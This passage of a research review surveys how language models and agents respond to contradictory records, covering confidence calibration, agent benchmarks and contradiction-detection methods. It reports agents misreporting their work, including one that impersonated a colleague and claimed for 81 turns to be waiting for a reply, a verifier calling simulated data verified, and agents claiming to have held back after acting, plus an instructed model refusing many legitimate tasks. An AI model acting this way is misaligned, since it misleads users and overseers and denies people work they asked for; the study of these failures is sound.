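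This shows that most of a trace is background, but it is weaker evidence that traces contain no reasons. The measure mainly captures what a text is about, so two opposite arguments about Seki will look alike. Jeripity Venkata also removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge" before comparing the texts, and these are the phrases most likely to explain why the model favored one source. Only GPT-4o's reasoning changed reliably with its answer, giving specific facts under one prompt and citing a lack of knowledge under the other.

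The explanations shown to users can also hide differences in the longer reasoning that some models produce first. In the three models that exposed this reasoning, the reasoning for opposite answers was less similar (0.709) than the explanations were (0.787). Most of that difference came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) also reports that nine open-weight models often settled on an answer internally before their written reasoning reached it.

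These studies of written reasoning examine conflicts between a document and a model's memory, so they don't directly test why a model favors one document over another. For the office file, a statement in the trace that R2 can't fit with R1 and R3 would be good evidence that the model detected the contradiction, although some agents acknowledge contrary evidence and continue anyway. If the trace also includes a reason for trusting the door log over the guard's note, the manager could test that reason by changing the detail it cites and running the file again. If the model still favors the door log, that detail probably didn't determine its choice.

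## Do models lower their confidence when evidence conflicts?

Models sometimes lower their confidence when evidence conflicts, but in most published tests it falls by only a few percentage points, and in some it rises. A rise can be correct, because the right change depends on how reliable each source is and what the model knew beforehand. Few tests control both. In a recent test that controlled both, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability nearly every time.

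### What confidence should do

Suppose a manager asks whether the employee had arrived by 9:30. The guard's note gives the arrival time as 9:00, which implies yes, and the door log gives it as 10:00, which implies no. Before reading either record, the manager considers the two answers equally likely. On questions like this, the guard's notes are right 90% of the time and the door log 80%. Their errors are independent, and nobody has forged either record.

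The table covers 200 hypothetical mornings like this one, with the employee in by 9:30 on half of them. It shows the number of mornings on which each combination of records would appear.

| What the records imply | In by 9:30 (of 100) | Not in by 9:30 (of 100) | Chance that the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard's note: yes (log not checked) | 90 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Guard's note: yes, door log: yes | 72 | 2 | 0.97 |
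| Guard's note: yes, door log: no | 18 | 8 | 0.69 |

Working in odds gives the same results faster. A source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and one that is right 80% of the time multiplies them by 4. If the two agree, the odds are 9 × 4 = 36 to 1, or about 97%. If they disagree, the odds are 9/4 = 2.25 to 1, or about 69%. So when the door log contradicts the note, the manager's confidence should fall by 21 points, from 90% to 69%, which is 28 points lower than if the two had agreed.

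Confidence should fall much less if the second source is unreliable. If the door log were right only 55% of the time, confidence should fall from 90% to 88%, and if it were right only half the time, confidence shouldn't fall at all. Strong prior knowledge also makes the fall smaller. A manager who was already 99% sure that the employee was in by 9:30 should be 99.9% sure after reading the guard's note and still 99.6% sure after also reading the door log.

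Confidence can even rise when evidence conflicts. Suppose the manager first reads an email implying no from a colleague who is right 60% of the time, and so should be 60% confident in no. The guard's note then implies yes, which makes the odds 9/1.5 = 6 to 1 in favour of yes, so the manager should now be 86% confident in yes.

All of this assumes that errors are independent. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that the same two reports can call for different levels of confidence, depending on whether one is a copy of the other, and that no rule based on the reports alone can be right in both cases. If somebody had filled in the door log from the guard's note, the manager's confidence would stay at 90% even though the two agree.

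### Three signals of confidence

A model's confidence can show in its statements ("I am 80% sure"), in the token probability of its answer, which most users never see, and in behaviour such as hedging, expressing doubt or declining to answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) warn in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that these signals are not interchangeable. The scores in *ConflictScore*, for instance, measure only hedging.

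The probability a model gives an answer and the confidence it states can move in different directions. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes a conversational test of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 172 of 200 cases, the probability of an answer rose but the model's stated confidence did not, and in 51 of those, stated confidence fell. Another small model, Phi-4, showed a different pattern, but the two signals disagreed in other models too.

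A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Expected calibration error, a common measure, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including those for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

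Good calibration doesn't show that a model responds to conflict. If a model reads only the guard's note, always reports 90% confidence, and is right 90% of the time over many mornings, its calibration error is zero. But it is right 97% of the time when the records agree and 69% of the time when they disagree, so its confidence is too low in the first case and far too high in the second. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, reveals the problem. This model scores 0.090, while one that used both records correctly would score 0.075 (lower is better).

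### A passage with half its sentences negated

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o on science questions, trivia and school maths problems. Each question came with a passage supporting the right answer. The researchers also made a contradictory version, which kept the whole passage and added negations of half its sentences, and a wrong version, which replaced every sentence with a conflicting one. They measured stated confidence, token probability and how consistently a model answered when asked the same question repeatedly. The table shows averages over both models and all three subjects, in percent.

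| Evidence | Stated confidence | Token probability | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 59 | 74 | 58 |
| Correct passage | 96 | 86 | 96 | 92 |
| Correct passage plus negated sentences | 95 | 83 | 93 | 89 |
| Every sentence replaced | 86 | 66 | 81 | 50 |

The contradictory passages raised confidence above the no-evidence baseline on all three measures, but the increase was statistically significant only for stated confidence. Kim and colleagues conclude that contradictory evidence affects models much as correct evidence does and does not weaken their beliefs.

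But the rise is reasonable. The contradictory version contained every correct sentence and added negations of only half of them, so it still favoured the right answer, and accuracy rose from 58% to 89%. The manager likewise goes from 50% to 69% confidence in yes after reading two records that disagree. Compared with the correct passage alone, which is a better baseline, the negated sentences lowered confidence by two or three points and accuracy by about three, so the models' confidence fell by roughly the right amount on average.

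GPT-3.5 on maths is the exception. The negated sentences cut its accuracy from 95% to 78%, but its stated confidence fell only from nearly 100% to 95%. It solved only 8% of these problems without a passage, so it couldn't use its own knowledge to tell which sentences were wrong. On the science questions, which both models could often answer without a passage, Kim and colleagues added more negated sentences until there were as many as correct ones, and stated confidence hardly changed. A reader with no other clue to which half was true should have lost most of the confidence gained from the passage.

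### Adding a second document to a first

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) separates these comparisons more clearly. It uses 920 yes/no health questions, such as whether exercise can lower cholesterol, each with one web page that supports the right answer and one that contradicts it. The researchers gave six models no document, the correct one, the wrong one, or both in either order.

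The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Meditron3-8B (a medical model), Phi-4, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. Each had to answer YES or NO, and the researchers used the probability of the more likely answer as the model's confidence. The table shows averages over the six models. The last column shows how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones, measured by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

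| Documents | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Correct only | 92 | 0.06 | 0.81 |
| Wrong only | 43 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Both, correct first | 83 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Both, wrong first | 71 | 0.17 | 0.65 |

Han and colleagues then compared each model's confidence before and after they added the second document. These are the average changes, in percentage points:

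| Model | Wrong added after correct | Wrong added before correct | Correct added before wrong | Correct added after wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −5.9 | −6.2 | −2.7 | −3.0 |
| Meditron3-8B | −7.8 | −9.7 | +0.2 | −1.7 |
| Phi-4 | −3.5 | −5.7 | +1.0 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | −1.7 | +0.7 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.8 | −1.8 | +2.5 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | −10.4 | −10.7 | +1.6 | +1.3 |
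| Average | −4.8 | −6.0 | +0.6 | −0.6 |

Adding a wrong document to a correct one lowered confidence in all six models. Adding a correct document to a wrong one raised it in five models when the correct document came first, but in only two when it came second. These increases were small. Han and colleagues suggest that confidence often depends more on which document dominates the answer than on the contradiction itself.

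Some asymmetry is reasonable, because the models could answer many of the questions correctly without the documents. Suppose a model assigns 82% confidence to the right answer before reading anything, and treats each document as 80% reliable. That confidence should be 95% with only the correct document, 53% with only the wrong one, and 82% with both. Adding the wrong document to the correct one should lower confidence, and adding the correct document to the wrong one should raise it. The direction of the results in Han and colleagues' study therefore doesn't show that the models mishandled conflict.

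More worryingly, the changes in the table imply that the models were only about five points less confident with the wrong document alone than with the correct document alone, although they were 49 points less accurate. A model that is already nearly certain of a wrong answer has little room to become more confident when it sees the correct document.

The measure also hides changes in a model's answer. Given only the page with the claim that exercise doesn't directly lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered NO with a probability that rounds to 1. When the researchers added the correct page in front of it, the model answered YES, again with a probability that rounds to 1. Its confidence therefore looks unchanged. Tracking one fixed answer, such as NO, would have shown its probability fall from about 1 to about 0.

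The same model went back to a near-certain NO when the two pages swapped places. Across the six models, reversing the order changed 11–25% of the answers but lowered average confidence by only about one point. A careful reader might be undecided between two such pages, but their order shouldn't make the reader almost certain of opposite answers.

These results come from small models, with reasoning mode turned off in those that had one. The models also had to answer only YES or NO, so the study can't show whether they would have warned a user about the disagreement.

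### An earlier opinion and separate searches

Two other 2026 studies are often relevant to this question, but neither measures how confidence changes when two supplied documents disagree. In *Confident but Conflicted* (2026), Qi and Lerman asked four models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.3 70B, Grok-3 and GPT-4o) how strongly they agreed with 12 health claims and how confident they were. They then showed each model its earlier position and a counter-claim it had written itself. They attributed the counter-claim to sources ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and varied the quality of the evidence behind it.

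For Qwen and Llama, Qi and Lerman could compare stated confidence with the token probabilities of the seven possible answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". They convert those probabilities into a certainty score between 0, if all seven are equally likely, and 1, if the model puts all its probability on one. The gap between the signals is:

gap = stated confidence − certainty score

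A model split evenly between "disagree" and "somewhat disagree" has a certainty score of 0.64. If it states a confidence of 0.95, the paper interprets the gap of 0.31 as overconfidence. But the split is only over how strongly to disagree, and the model may be quite sure that the claim is false. The certainty score also isn't a probability of being right, so a gap doesn't necessarily mean that the model is miscalibrated.

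Larger shifts of opinion went with a larger gap in Qwen and with larger changes in the spread of token probabilities in Llama. Both correlations were weak (0.18 and 0.19), so each measure accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The Llama measure also doesn't record the direction of the change, so it doesn't show whether the counter-claim made the model less certain. All four models mostly held to their positions on clearly false claims, which is appropriate when prior knowledge is good and the objection is weak.

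The other study seems to show that confidence falls when sources disagree. In *Contradiction to Consensus*, Biswas and Uzuner (2026) collected evidence on scientific, medical and political claims from Wikipedia, the medical database PubMed and Google. They had five models (Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 405B, Phi-4, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Large) label each claim, for example as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They then recorded the token probability of each label. These probabilities were generally highest when evidence from all three sources led to the same label, lower when only two matched, and lowest when all three differed.

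However, the researchers calculated these probabilities separately for each source, so the model never processed the sources together. A more likely explanation is that some claims are harder than others. Vague or incomplete evidence lowers a model's confidence in each label and also makes the three labels less likely to match. Different labels don't always mean the evidence is contradictory. PubMed may support a claim about a rare disease that Wikipedia doesn't mention, and a model that labels the Wikipedia evidence "not enough information" would be correct. The result suggests that disagreement between separate runs is a useful warning sign, but not that models lower their confidence when given conflicting sources.

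### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent disagreement between the studies arises because they compare different things. The last column of the table below shows what a careful reader would do.

| Change in the evidence | What happened to confidence | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| None → correct passage plus some negated sentences | Rose | Rise, if the correct part is stronger |
| Correct passage → the same plus some negated sentences | Fell slightly | Fall |
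| Correct document → both documents | Fell | Fall |
| Wrong document → both documents | Rose or fell slightly | Rise, if prior knowledge supports the correct one |

A model's confidence can reasonably stay the same when evidence conflicts. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1, one correct passage and then added two passages supporting a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same, while their calibration became much worse. Liu and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence, but the models may have followed the majority, which the researchers had made wrong. Suppose a yes/no question has three independent sources, each right 80% of the time. If the first says yes, a reader should be 80% confident in yes. If the other two then say no, the reader should be 80% confident in no. The models'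 calibration suffered either way, but their steady confidence alone doesn't show that they ignored the conflict.

Prior knowledge also makes the results hard to compare. Someone who knows that exercise can lower cholesterol can reasonably stay confident after reading a page that denies it, but the same confidence would be unjustified about an invented employee's arrival time. GPT-3.5 couldn't check the negated maths solutions against its own knowledge, so its trouble with them is a better guide to how it would handle case files than its results on trivia.

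The choice of signal also matters. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models rarely give probabilities in the middle of the range. Such a model may have trouble giving the 69% that the manager's two records support. It might give 95% on some files and 5% on others, so its average could be sensible even though its answer on every file was badly wrong.

A model can also detect a conflict without becoming more likely to change its answer. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models detected conflicts between documents about 90% of the time. But they needed more contrary evidence to change their answers when they had evidence on both sides than when they had only their prior beliefs.

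### Can models calculate the right confidence?

The best recent models can lower their confidence when evidence conflicts, if the prompt tells them how reliable the sources are. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, gave models a yes/no question with a stated prior probability and six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time. The researchers varied how much reports from the same source shared their errors, from not at all to completely, and gave the models all the numbers needed to calculate the exact answer.

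Suppose the prior odds are even and all six reports say yes. If their errors are independent, the right probability is 98%. If the two sources each repeat themselves, the six reports count as only two, and the right probability is 78%. Suppose instead that four independent reports say yes and two say no. The two no reports cancel two of the yes reports, leaving two yes reports and a probability of 78% again.

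With reasoning set to low, Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the correct probability in 2,974 of 2,976 cases, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 2,975. Many of these cases contained conflicting reports. The smaller models, tested with reasoning switched off, did worse. GPT-6 Luna most often repeated the prior probability, as if it had no reports. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement. When one source repeated the same report three times, Haiku counted it as nearly three independent reports instead of one.

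Older results are less encouraging. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) concludes that models generally break the rules of probability when updating their beliefs from a prompt, though access to suitable tools helps. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable models followed these rules more closely, which fits the near-perfect scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol.

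Real documents don't come with a numerical reliability such as 65%. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues used words to describe how much the reports depended on each other and left out some of the numbers. Opus then matched the original probabilities in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435. A mismatch may not be an error, because the original probabilities depended on the missing numbers. But the results show that the first test leaves out the hardest part of reading a case file, which is judging how far to trust each record. No published test seems to measure how these newer models' confidence changes when ordinary documents contradict each other.

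### A design that isolates conflict

Comparing files that agree with files that disagree isn't quite enough, because a file whose records disagree also has weaker evidence for its best answer. To separate the two effects, a researcher could build files about invented events, each with two documents of the same length, and tell the model how reliable each document is:

| File | First document | Second document | Right confidence in yes |
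|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes, 90% reliable | Yes, 80% reliable | 97% |
| B | Yes, 90% reliable | No, 80% reliable | 69% |
| C | Yes, 60% reliable | Yes, 60% reliable | 69% |
| D | Yes, 90% reliable | Irrelevant | 90% |

The difference between A and B shows whether confidence falls enough when the second document supports the opposite answer. B and C contain equally strong evidence for yes, but only B contains a conflict. If a model is less confident in B than in C, it is reacting to the conflict and not just to the strength of the evidence. D measures the effect of extra text, which can be large. In Liu and colleagues' study, adding irrelevant passages to a correct one raised stated confidence.

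The researcher should record the model's probability for yes even when it answers no, so that a switch between answers isn't mistaken for steady confidence. The researcher should also present each file in both orders and swap the roles of yes and no in half of the files. Stated confidence and hedging should be measured in separate sessions, because asking for a percentage may prompt the model to compare the evidence.

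A second set of the same files could give ordinary clues to reliability, such as whether a guard saw the employee arrive or only heard about it later. These versions have no exact right answer, but a model should still be less confident in B than in A. If a model gets the first set right but its confidence doesn't fall in the second, it can do the arithmetic but is either failing to notice the conflict or misjudging how far to trust the sources.

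## What do agents do when the records they retrieve disagree?

Agents often carry on with a task when the records they retrieve disagree. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks that were identical except that the evidence in one version conflicted. The best model handled both versions correctly in only 40% of the pairs. Agents react much more reliably to an error message than to a record that is wrong but looks normal.

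### Records that arrive one at a time

A model given the whole office file in its prompt has both the guard's note and the door log from the start. An agent has to fetch each record with a tool call, and after each one it can fetch another, take an action or stop. Whether it encounters a contradiction therefore depends on which records it chooses to fetch.

Suppose a manager asks an agent to find out when the employee arrived and to notify payroll if it was after 9:30. The door log gives 10:00 and the guard's note gives 9:00. An agent that opens only the door log sends the notice without discovering the conflict. One that opens the guard's note after sending the notice finds the conflict too late, and mentioning it in a final message won't restore the employee's pay. An agent that opens both records first is in much the same position as a model given the whole file, except that reporting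 the disagreement is no longer a complete answer, because the agent must also decide whether to notify payroll.

An agent does have one advantage because it can look for more evidence. It could check the server's login time or ask the manager whether the door's clock is right.

### A 2024 file and a 2025 registry entry

AgentAbstain contains 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, such as file systems, shops and travel bookings. The agent can properly complete one task in each pair, while the other has a single change that gives it a reason to refuse or ask the user a question. Conflicting evidence is one of eight such reasons, which also include missing details, broken tools and high-stakes requests.

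In one task, the user asks the agent to open a presentation that should be the approved 2024 draft of some privacy legislation and write a briefing on it. The agent must first check that the file's metadata and title slide match that description, and confirm in a registry of reports that the approved version is the 2024 one. But the metadata gives the version as 2024 and the registry gives 2025. An agent that writes the briefing anyway chooses for the user which record to trust.

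A program checks the log of tool calls to see whether the agent wrote the briefing. GPT-5.4 reads the agent's final message, without seeing the log, and judges whether the agent refused, asked a question or pointed out the problem. Together, the two checks give four possible outcomes. The percentages are shares of all runs across the eight categories in which the agent should have stopped.

| | Message flags the problem | Message doesn't flag it |
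|---|---|---|
| Briefing not written | Correct (59.9%) | Silent stop (17.8%) |
| Briefing written | Acts, then claims to have held back (2.6%) | Carries on regardless (19.7%) |

Half of the tasks ask only for a report, and their score depends only on the message. A model gets credit for a pair only if it also completes the version without a problem, and choosing at random can't score above 25%.

Conflicting evidence was the hardest category. The 17 models passed an average of 28% of pairs, compared with 67% when the agent simply lacked a necessary tool. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 40%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 37% each, while GPT-5.5 got 30%. The models passed the consistent versions 43 percentage points more often than the contradictory ones, so the underlying tasks were not the obstacle. When a model had completed the consistent version, it handled the contradictory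 one correctly only about 32% of the time on average.

These figures rest on just 30 pairs. Opus 4.7's 40% is 12 pairs, so its true rate on similar tasks could plausibly be from 25% to 58%, and a gap of one or two pairs between models is too small to show which is better. Each model also attempted each task only once. When Liu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 three times, the result changed for about a fifth of all pairs. The low average is more reliable than the ranking, although any flaws in the 30 pairs would affect the results of all 17 models.

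The category also mixes pairs in which two retrieved records disagree with pairs in which a record disagrees with the user, as when the user mentions a 2 pm meeting and the calendar lists it at 3 pm. A sensible assistant asked to forward the confirmation for that meeting might forward it and mention the time, but the scoring would treat this as a failure because the agent acted. Liu and colleagues label the two situations in their data but don't report separate scores. In the presentation example, the user also told the agent to check the registry, so the task is closer to prompted detection than to spontaneous flagging, which makes the low scores more worrying.

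### Carrying on with both records in view

Liu and colleagues also worked out when agents went wrong in 1,637 runs where the reason to stop appeared only in a tool's output. These runs cover conflicting evidence, broken tools and dangers that emerge partway through, and the paper doesn't give separate results for conflicting evidence.

| What happened | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The problem appeared in a tool's output and the agent carried on | 74% |
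| The agent never retrieved the output that would have revealed the problem | 23% |
| The agent acted before it could have known | 3% |

Some models search less thoroughly than others. Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the GPT-5 models missed the problem in at most 3% of their runs, while the other models missed it in 8–20%.

The low figure for acting too early may not carry over to real work. Reference solutions for conflicting-evidence tasks average 6.7 tool calls because these tasks require the agent to compare several sources before it reports or acts. The manager's request about payroll gives an agent no such reason to open a second record.

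The paper describes the 74% as mostly a failure of compliance rather than awareness, but the logs can't establish this, because a model can have both records in its context without comparing them. In one task, the agent had to match peaks in a user's heart rate with a location log, and two entries put the user about 7 kilometres apart within ten minutes. None of the ten models named in the paper worked out whether the journey was possible. Some called a verification tool that only compared timestamps and treated a pass as conclusive. Others explained the gap away with phrases such as "likely in transit".

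That explanation may be more reasonable than the paper suggests. Seven kilometres in ten minutes is 42 kilometres an hour, which is impossible on foot but ordinary in a car. Three outside annotators reviewed 40 pairs from the benchmark. They disagreed about only one, a conflicting-evidence pair that two of them judged flawed. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable readings of records that don't strictly contradict each other.

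Telling agents to check for contradictions helped some models and hurt another. Liu and colleagues added an instruction to check that the request was consistent and that tool results didn't contradict it, and to refuse or ask if any check failed. Across all eight categories, Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from 40% to 63% of pairs and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 37% to 58%. Opus 4.7 fell from 59% to 51% because it held back on 41% of the tasks it should have completed, up from 19%.

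### Wrong values that come without an error message

An agent may also react more to the form of a tool's output than to its content. Kraishan (2026) tested this in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* with 24 multi-step tasks in areas such as file systems, share trading and travel. The six models tested were the standard and reasoning versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

At one point in each run, a tool call either failed openly (a timeout, a missing tool or a rejected parameter) or succeeded but returned a wrong value. To produce the wrong values, the test software shifted a number by 20–60%, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. The underlying data stayed correct and later calls worked normally, so a second query could have exposed the error. Another model then judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

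| What the tool returned | Treated as a problem |
|---|---|
| An explicit error | 91.3% |
| A plausible wrong value | 58.8% |
| A correct value | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem with more than a quarter of the correct values, so wrong values raised the rate by only 32 points, compared with 64.5 for explicit errors. The judge's codes matched a human's on 86% of the trials that both coded.

The 58.8% isn't quite a detection rate for contradictions, because some wrong values don't contradict anything the agent has read. A fuel reading above the tank's capacity is a contradiction, but a share price that is 30% too high may not conflict with any other record. Some of the missed errors were therefore probably impossible to catch without another query, but the results don't separate them from the rest.

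Failing to notice a wrong value rarely changed what the agents did. After a corrupted result, they left the environment in the same state as in a normal run 60.4% of the time, almost as often as two normal runs matched each other (63.3%). The errors mainly affected what the agents told the user. In 39% of the corrupted trials, they used or reported the value as if it were correct, and Kraishan notes that some glossed over an inconsistency in doing so.

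The reasoning versions noticed problems 9.3 points less often than the standard ones, but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Both recovered from the faults about equally well. An agent that noticed a problem without writing it down counts as having missed it, which may affect reasoning models more if they do their checking in text that the judge doesn't see.

For the two Claude models, Kraishan also added a line to the prompt asking the agent to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. The longer instruction in AgentAbstain had more effect, possibly because it was more specific about what to look for and what to do if a check failed, although the models and tasks were also different.

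### From a false record to the wrong action

When two records disagree, the natural next step for an agent is to query one of them again. In a test of one small model, Qwen3-8B, the model often queried again after a failed call but not after a false record. Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, used simulated customer-service tasks for a shop. They replayed a correct series of actions up to the point where the agent looks up an order, then replaced only the result of that lookup with an error message, a false order status, or somebody else's payment ID.

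At that step and the following ones, the researchers recorded the probability of each possible action, which could be any of 16 tool calls or a reply to the customer. After an error message, the most likely action changed in 28 cases, and in 16 of those the new action was to read the data again. After a false status, the most likely action changed in 15 cases. Nine of the new actions would have modified the shop's data, and none would have read it again. A false payment ID never changed the most likely action.

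Xu and colleagues also measured how surprising the model found each false record. Surprise here is the average negative log probability of the record's tokens, and the researchers compare it with and without the earlier conversation:

change in surprise = surprise given the whole conversation − surprise given only the tool's format

This difference is normally negative, because context makes a correct record easier to predict. When the false payment ID contradicted an ID written out earlier in the conversation, the difference rose in 30 of 31 cases. The false status produced no clear rise. Noticing that error often required inferring the correct status from the customer's description and the shop's policy.

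The signal was clearest for the explicit conflict, which didn't change the model's next step, and weak for the implicit conflict, which sometimes pushed the model towards changing an order. This fits the earlier finding that models can register a conflict without using it and register implicit conflicts less well.

Going ahead was reasonable in eight cases, however, because nothing earlier in the conversation limited what the status could be, so the agent had no reason to doubt the record. Xu and colleagues also measured only the model's immediate preferences and didn't let it finish the tasks, so nobody knows how many orders it would have wrongly changed.

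### Evidence in runs that failed

An agent gets more chances to correct a mistake over a longer task. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received contained evidence of the mistake.

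Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. In 68 of them, something in the record contradicted the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed. The agents acted on that evidence in seven runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but continued anyway in 19. One agent assigned to verify results noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

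The study included only failed runs, so its 10% figure doesn't measure how often agents act on contrary evidence overall. When agents notice such evidence and correct themselves, the run usually succeeds and is left out of the sample. Suppose contrary evidence turns up in 1,000 runs. Agents act on it in 900, of which 890 succeed, and ignore it in the other 100, which all fail. A researcher who collected only the failures would find 110 runs, and agents would have acted on the evidence in ten of them. That is 9%, close to the study's result, even though agents acted on the evidence in 90% of all 1,000 runs.

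The study is better evidence of how runs fail. Agents responded to a sign of trouble in 34 of the runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but none of these responses fully removed the original error. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. In the payroll example, such an agent would notice that the guard's note doesn't fit, open three more files, and still treat 10:00 as the arrival time.

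A language model, Claude, did the annotation, and Wang and colleagues don't report how well its annotations agree with human ones. Claude also had the information that each run had failed, and a clue that looks decisive in hindsight may have looked like one odd detail among hundreds at the time. Most of the runs come from two older systems, so the exact proportions may not apply to current agents.

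### Memories that later events overturn

Personal assistants face the same problem over months instead of minutes. In an example from *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user mentions cycling to work every day, and months later asks how to recover from a broken leg. The second message conflicts with the assumption that the user still cycles to work, but it doesn't contradict the first message, since both were true when the user wrote them.

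The benchmark has 400 such scenarios, placed in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the new message implies a different value for the same fact, such as when a user who lived in Seattle mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the others, as with the broken leg, a change in one fact undermines another. The researchers test each scenario with three prompts: a direct question about whether the old fact still holds, an ordinary request that depends on it, such as for a commuting plan, and a request that assumes it is still true. The table shows the percentage of correct responses for scenarios in which the same fact changed.

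| Model | Direct question | Ordinary request | Request that assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 | 71 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 | 39 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 | 29 | 2 |

When the change affected a different fact, Gemini's scores fell to 69%, 55% and 14%. It was still the best model, scoring 55.2% overall. Existing memory systems, some of which keep both the old and new statements, scored at most 18%, although they ran on the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Chao and colleagues built a prototype that selects which old memories to retire whenever new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68%.

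The gap between the first and last columns resembles the gap between detecting a contradiction when prompted and flagging one spontaneously. Gemini usually identified the old fact as expired when asked about it, but mostly responded as if it were still true when the user assumed so. An agent told "the employee arrived at 10:00, so notify payroll" might likewise act on that arrival time, even with the guard's note in its memory.

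Some of the lowest scores may reflect strict marking. For example, one request assumes the old fact by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. A user who has since broken a leg may still want the bike maintained, so an assistant that provides the plan isn't necessarily wrong, though it would do better to mention the leg. All 400 scenarios also contain an outdated memory, so a model that treated everything it had learned months ago as unreliable could score well on them.

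## Which methods make contradictions easier to catch?

Several methods make contradictions easier to catch, but each works on only some kinds. A model finds more of the conflicting sentences in a document if the ones it has already found are deleted and it is asked again, and a search step helps find conflicts between documents. Comparing records in pairs can't find a contradiction like the one among R1, R2 and R3, where every pair is compatible. An ordinary program can find that contradiction every time by treating statements about time as a graph, but a model usually has to extract the statements first, and it makes mistakes in doing so. Most of the results below come from models released in 2024 or 2025, so newer models may gain less from these methods.

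### Asking again with the evidence removed

A model that has found one contradiction in a document may stop looking. Researchers at American Express try to prevent this with a method called redact-and-retry, which they describe in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*:

1. Ask the model whether the document contradicts itself and, if so, which sentences conflict.
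2. If it answers yes, delete the sentences it quoted.
3. Ask the same question about the remaining text, and repeat until the model answers no.
4. As an optional filter, show the model all the quoted sentences and ask which are truly inconsistent.

The test used ContraDoc's 449 contradictory documents, which average 38 sentences and contain one inconsistent sentence each, and 442 consistent documents. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the contradictory documents. The last two columns cover only the documents that GPT-4o flagged.

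| Method | Found the inconsistent sentence | Sentences quoted | Calls to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 54% | 2.1 | 1 |
| Redact-and-retry | 63% | 6.4 | about 4 |
| Redact-and-retry with filter | 57% | 2.3 | about 5 |

The filter removes most of the roughly ten-point gain, but without it the reader has three times as many sentences to check.

The method also can't help if the model answers no the first time, as GPT-4o did for 24% of the contradictory documents. It doesn't reduce false alarms either: GPT-4o wrongly flagged 40% of the consistent documents with or without the retries. It quoted as many sentences from those as from the contradictory ones, so a long list of quotes doesn't show that a document has a contradiction. Asking GPT-4o to review its own answer cut false alarms to 14%, but it found the inconsistent sentence in only 49% of the contradictory documents.

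Retries helped more when the researchers joined documents so that each combined document contained two inconsistent sentences. GPT-4o never found both in one pass, but found both 35% of the time with retries. The filter cut this to 5%, perhaps because the model receives only the quoted sentences at that stage, not the document around them.

Deleting evidence can also hide a contradiction. Suppose the door log conflicts with both the guard's note and a colleague's email. If the model quotes the log and the note first, and the log is then deleted, the email has nothing left to contradict in the next round. The user never learns that two sources disagree with the log.

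### Searching a whole collection

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep et al., 2025) describes CLAIRE, an agent that searches Wikipedia for anything that contradicts a given fact. It uses the passages it finds to choose its next search, with up to ten steps and 15 passages per search. It can also look up how two similarly named people or things differ, or ask for an explanation of a technical term. At the end, it gives the fact an inconsistency score between 0 and 1.

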